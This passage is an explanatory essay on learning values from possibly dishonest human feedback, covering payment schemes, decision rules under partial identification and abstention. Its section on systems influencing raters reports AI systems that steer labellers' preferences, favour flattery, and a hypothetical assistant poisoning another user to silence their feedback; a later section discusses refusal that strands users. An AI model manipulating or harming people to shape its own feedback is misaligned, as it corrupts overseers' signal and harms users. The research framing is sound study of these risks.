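Output agreement also penalizes unusual opinions. A nurse who prefers a blunt warning but expects most people to choose the gentle one will earn more by choosing the gentle one. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, addresses this by also asking people to predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% choose the blunt warning when the typical prediction was 20%, a blunt answer earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and a gentle answer earns ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Prelec proved that answering truthfully is an equilibrium if there are enough people and they start from the same beliefs about the population.

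In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a payment scheme meant to make uninformative answers unprofitable. It rewards labellers for agreeing on the same question and subtracts the agreement expected between answers to different questions. With £1 at stake and the replies in random order, labellers who share a strategy would earn the following:

| Shared strategy | Agreement, same comparison | Agreement, different comparisons | Pay |
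|---|---|---|---|
| Answer truthfully | 68% | 50% | 18p |
| Always choose the first reply | 100% | 100% | 0p |
| Reverse every truthful answer | 68% | 50% | 18p |
| Always choose the longer reply | 100% | 50% | 50p |

Always choosing the first reply no longer pays. Reversing every answer pays as much as answering truthfully, so the payments cannot resolve the ambiguous sign in Maya's case. Choosing the longer reply pays best because people agree on length more easily than on quality. Someone with several accounts can also collect payments by making those accounts agree, and payments of this size won't change the answers of someone whom a sponsor pays more.

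### Systems that influence their raters

An AI system can also change its own feedback by influencing the people who give it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that one video about an AI agent's abilities significantly shifted labellers' preferences. The paper recommends using such videos to correct labellers' beliefs about what the agent can do, but a misleading video might shift preferences just as easily.

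This kind of influence can be unplanned. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training conversational AI models for a commercial product, reports that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. A model that predicts these clicks therefore favours flattery. The developers decided such predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies.

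More capable systems might influence people because it serves their goals. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes two people who want different mixes of two vaccines. Each has an AI assistant that learns what its user wants by watching what people say. One assistant can poison the other's user, who then gives no feedback, so the other assistant cannot learn what to make. The first assistant has a reason to do this if silencing the other user benefits it more than hearing their feedback would.

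Ward proposes a shared value prior, which makes each assistant assume that all people want similar things. An assistant can then learn what its own user wants from what the other user says, and would lose that information by silencing them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is a temporary solution at best, because once an assistant has learned all it can about its own user, the other user's answers no longer help it, and it can start manipulating that user. Ward accepted the objection and was unsure whether to endorse the assumption, but suggested that an assistant would stay uncertain for longer if people's preferences changed over time.

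The assumption that people have similar values may also be false. Many of the raters described earlier disagreed about tone, length and harm, and an assistant that treats their values as similar will draw wrong conclusions about its own user. Even if the assumption is true, Ward notes, an assistant that values people's answers might interrogate them for as much information as possible.

Ward also proves that manipulation can make preferences unidentifiable. Suppose a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and its choice does not depend on what the person wants. The person's behaviour would then be the same whatever they wanted, so an observer could learn nothing about their preferences from it. The problem arises even if the manipulator does not act, as long as an observer cannot tell whether it has. Behaviour becomes informative again if some people are harder to push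 in certain directions than others, but only to an observer who knows how the manipulator's influence varies with what people want.

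## Choosing a policy when several targets fit the data

A developer may have to release a system while several accounts of what honest raters want still fit the data. Governments face the same problem when they must choose a policy before anyone can tell which is better, and economists have worked out rules for making that choice.

In the 60% example, suppose that at most 30% of the answers are dishonest. The bounds derived earlier then put h, the fraction of honest raters who favour A, between 0.3/0.7 and 0.6/0.7, or 3/7 and 6/7. Let deploying A be worth h, the share of honest raters who get the reply they favour, and let deploying B be worth 1 − h. A system that gives A a fraction a of the time is then worth

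W = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

### Three rules

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Manski, who derived the bounds with Horowitz, sets out three ways to choose.

- **Expected value:** give every possible h a probability, called a prior, and choose the a with the highest average W.
- **Worst case, or maximin:** choose the a whose lowest possible W is highest.
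- **Minimax regret:** regret is the gap between W and the best result available to someone who knew h. Choose the a whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If every h in the range is equally likely, the average h is 9/14. A is then worth 9/14 on average and B is worth 5/14, so the expected-value rule always uses A.

The worst-case rule chooses a = 1/2, where W is 1/2 whatever h is. If the system uses A more than half the time, W is lowest at h = 3/7, where it equals (4 − a)/7, so using A less would raise this minimum. If the system uses A less than half the time, W is lowest at h = 6/7, where it equals (1 + 5a)/7, so using A more would raise this minimum.

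Only the ends of the range matter for the regret rule. If h = 6/7, A is the better reply and the regret is 5(1 − a)/7. If h = 3/7, B is better and the regret is a/7. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, which gives a = 5/6 and a regret of 5/42, or about 0.12.

| Rule | Use of A | Average value, uniform prior | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100% | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
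| Worst case | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Minimax regret | 83% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The rules disagree only because the system can mix replies. If it had to give everyone the same reply, all three would choose A. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains that the regret rule mixes, when it can, to balance the worst losses from each possible mistake. In Manski's example, the worst-case rule doesn't mix, because both options can be at their worst together. In our case, whatever is bad for A is good for B, so an even split cancels the uncertainty.

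### What the rules take for granted

The expected-value rule assumes the probabilities are credible. The other two rules need no probabilities, but they need the limit λ, which cannot be determined from the data.

The worst-case rule also doesn't account for how much there is to gain. A could be better by 5/7 and B by only 1/7, but the rule treats them alike. It can also change abruptly, always using A when λ is 19% but only half the time when λ is 21%. The regret rule changes gradually. For λ between 20% and 40%, it uses A with probability 1/2 + 0.1/λ, which falls from 100% to 75% as λ rises. But regret depends on the options available, so adding a third reply can change the rule's choice between the first two.

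Mixing suits a system that answers many separate requests. If the developer must make one irreversible choice for everyone, mixing means picking a policy at random. There is then a one in six chance of picking B, which could lose 5/7.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) show in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that the rules have further problems when data are limited. They study a choice between a new policy and the status quo, using estimates with normally distributed errors. The worst-case rule keeps the status quo whatever the data show. If the identified set is wide enough, infinitely many rules are best by the regret criterion, and these can recommend different policies for the same data. The usual minimum standard rejects a rule only if another does at least as well in every possible world and better in some, and here it eliminates nothing.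 Even a rule that adopts the policy only when the evidence looks bad passes, because it does better than its rivals in some possible world.

Manski warns against accepting the simplest explanation to avoid the choice, since he knows of no serious reason to think simpler explanations are more likely to be true. He also objects, as Pearl does, to studying compliers merely because the data identify the effect on them.

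### Why more answers leave the prior in place

More feedback could not change the odds between a rater's sincere values and their mirror image, because both predicted the same choices. The same is true of any observationally equivalent candidates, since Bayesian updating multiplies their prior probabilities by the same likelihood.

To put this formally, let φ be everything that unlimited data would reveal, such as the 60% share for A, and let θ be the target. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, state that the likelihood is flat over the identified set:

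P(data | φ, θ) = P(data | φ, θ′) for all θ and θ′ compatible with φ.

Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | φ, data) = P(θ | φ).

The data can teach the developer about φ, but once φ is known, beliefs about θ are whatever the prior said they should be.

For example, h is 3/7 if all the dishonest 30% chose A, and 6/7 if they all chose B. One developer considers these cases equally likely, so the average h is 0.64 and A looks better. Another considers the first case nine times as likely as the second, so the average is 0.47 and B looks better. They would still disagree after a million more answers, because the answers would not change either developer's odds. In *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) make the point that a Bayesian decision can depend on the prior even with unlimited data.

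Data can still change beliefs about the target by moving the range. If 90% of answers had favoured A, h would have to be at least 6/7. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes this indirect learning, and also considers researchers who think an identifying assumption might be true. Suppose a developer gives a 50% chance each to everyone being honest and to exactly 30% being dishonest, and treats all values of h, and of the dishonest raters' share for A, as equally likely. An observed share of 60% is more typical of the second case, so the chance that everyone is honest falls to 41% and stays there however many answers arrive. In the paper's setting too, data never fully confirm or refute the assumption.

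### Whether to rely on a prior

A prior lets a developer use knowledge that the answers don't contain. If sponsors in earlier projects nearly always paid for A, a developer has good reason to discount A's lead, but that history affects the choice under the worst-case and regret rules only if it changes the range. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* shows that a prior can sometimes identify a quantity that the data alone do not, for instance by linking it to one that the data do identify.

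The prior also matters little if the range is narrow. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) compared an ordinary Bayesian analysis of the oil market with one that allowed every prior over the identified set. Both gave similar estimates of the effects of oil supply disruptions. The paper notes, however, that in some other applications much of the apparent information came from the prior.

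Readers may mistake the prior for evidence. With a uniform prior and unlimited data, a developer could report a 90% probability that h is between 0.45 and 0.84, although values just outside that interval fit the data equally well. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, recommend also reporting the identified set and information about the prior within it.

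A compromise is to use a prior only for φ, where data can correct it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes an approach that combines one such prior with every possible distribution over the identified set. Christensen and colleagues similarly calculate each option's largest regret for many plausible values of φ, average the results and choose the option with the lowest average. They applied this to 14 job-training trials, and for some groups it gave a different recommendation from treating the best estimate of φ as correct.

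Even with this compromise, the decision-maker must choose whether to settle on a plan before seeing the data or decide afterwards. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, find that these two approaches generally lead to different decisions when the rule uses many priors.

### Deciding what to ask next

The developer could postpone the choice and look for data that distinguish between the remaining targets. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) does this for medical decisions by asking clinicians which of two outcomes they prefer. Its method picks the question expected to reveal most about the proportion of patients for whom treatment is preferable, because that proportion determines the best policy.

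In the 60% example, the corresponding quantity is h, the probability that a randomly chosen verified honest rater picks A. If 65 out of 100 such raters choose A, a 95% confidence interval for h runs from about 56% to 74%. Every value in that interval favours A, so the three rules agree.

The value of learning h depends on the rule. Under the uniform prior, B has a one in six chance of being better, and using A when B is better loses 1/14 on average. Knowing h exactly would therefore gain only 1/84, or about 12,000 better-served users in a million. A developer who follows the regret rule could be losing as much as 5/42, or about 119,000 users in a million, and so has much more reason to learn h.

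*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) discusses comparing research designs by their worst-case regret, which it interprets as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation. An audit showing that at most 25% of the existing answers were dishonest would reduce the developer's largest regret from 0.12 to 0.06, and one showing that at most 20% were dishonest would reduce it to zero.

Choosing questions cleverly matters less if they are all of the same kind. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons selected either at random or by a method based on the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty-based method gave little or no improvement in how often judges preferred the trained model's replies, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, whose average score on general tests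 fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge, with random comparisons but hardly changed with selected ones. AI judges supplied all the labels, so the experiment didn't test whether verified or repeated answers would help against dishonest raters.

A developer should also decide whether it will use the answers for one decision or many. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on allocating donor hearts, points out that low regret over one set of policies generally doesn't carry over to another. Verified answers may show that reply A beats reply B without revealing anything about a new reply C. Learning people's underlying values takes more questions but is worthwhile if the options keep changing.

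### Serving users differently

If each user can choose between A and B, the developer no longer needs to know h. Giving everyone the reply they prefer is worth 1 in this example, whatever the split, while A alone is worth at most 6/7. A dishonest user who chooses the wrong setting affects only their own replies.

This works well for tone or length, where a setting is easy to provide and one person's choice hardly affects anyone else, but not for requests that would cause harm, such as help poisoning a neighbour's dog. It also helps little if users are torn or don't care, and Shirali and colleagues showed that nobody can tell from anonymous answers how much preferences vary.

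Saravanan and colleagues decide whether to ask again, personalise or average the answers by comparing two measures with thresholds, which someone still has to choose. They first check N, the share of people with no preference, and then V, the persistent disagreement. Their guarantee requires many answers when the measures are close to the thresholds. For one comparison, with both measures 0.1 away and a 95% chance of choosing correctly, it requires about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 answers with an option to abstain, although far fewer were enough in their simulations.

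### Declining to act

*SafeCommit* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for AI agents that act on uncertain memories:

1. List the situations compatible with what the agent has seen.
2. Keep only the actions that are safe in all of them. If any remain, choose the one with the best reward after a penalty for side effects.
3. If none remain, make the most useful enquiry and start again.
4. If no enquiry is useful enough, defer, pass the decision to someone else or abstain. If the budget runs out, use a cautious fallback.

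If "safe" meant that most honest raters favour a reply, neither A nor B would count as safe in the example, so the system would have to ask or abstain. The procedure also protects people only if the true situation is on the list. If 40% of answers were dishonest, a list that assumes at most 30% are might omit the true situation.

Abstaining has drawbacks too. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusing to act can strand the user, and that a system trained to refuse when something looks suspicious may still carry out a dangerous action that looks ordinary. It recommends limiting the scope of an action rather than simply allowing or refusing it.

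Suppose that passing a request to a person is worth 0.6, as much as giving 60% of honest raters the reply they prefer. Under the worst-case rule, the model would always pass the request on, because A and B can guarantee only 0.5. Under the expected-value rule with a uniform prior, it would still use A, which is worth 0.64. Declining to answer is most useful when a mistake would be serious or permanent and a good alternative exists, and it is a poor response to minor disagreements, such as one about bullet points.

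### Learning values without a right answer

All these rules assume that one of the candidates is correct. In *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, Saarinen (2024) doubts that people have one fixed set of values for an AI to learn, because small changes in context alter what seems right. For example, leaving a party early is usually fine, but perhaps not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. Saarinen reviews three proposals that could work without a fixed set of values.

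Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms consider how people settle disputes when nobody can compare their happiness directly. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Alice thinks she has twice as much at stake as Bob, while Bob thinks she has half as much. They take turns adjusting their estimates until they agree on a ratio of Alice's stake to Bob's, and whoever has more at stake by that ratio gets the cookie. If they settle on 1.5, Alice gets it, and if they settle on 0.8, Bob does. The agreed ratio is a convention and could have been different. The procedure doesn't need a prior over their true stakes, but it rewards whoever gives way least, which is a problem if some participants are dishonest. Saarinen adds that people can also agree to do something wrong, such as rob a bank.

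Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change over time take a weighted average of the beliefs and utilities of their past, present and future selves. In Saarinen's example, someone is deciding how much income to save for retirement.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Half the weight on the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.3 | 7.25 |
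| Save 10% | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6.7 | 6 |

The weights determine the answer, just as a prior does in the expected-value rule. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to past selves who made sacrifices and to future selves who share more of the present self's beliefs and hopes, but offers no fixed formula.

Abram Demski's proposal applies quantilising, described earlier, to systems that judge one another. People start with several collections of question-answering systems that they consider safe, and a way to rank the systems in each collection. The procedure draws systems at random from the top few per cent of each collection. One system proposes a new collection, another proposes a way to rank its members, and the best-ranked members form the next layer. This continues until new layers stop changing, though people can always add another.

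Saarinen considers this the most promising of the three because it aims to improve on people's initial judgements while leaving them open to revision. But it is still a sketch, and a commenter on the essay argued that convergence would be hard to prove for an AI that can modify itself. Also, if dishonest people supply the first rankings, later layers inherit their standards unless something in the process corrects them.

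The underlying difficulty, as Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values*, is that comparing final values seems to require a further standard. Bargaining, weights and initial rankings can each supply one, but the developer still has to decide whose bargaining, weights or rankings to use.
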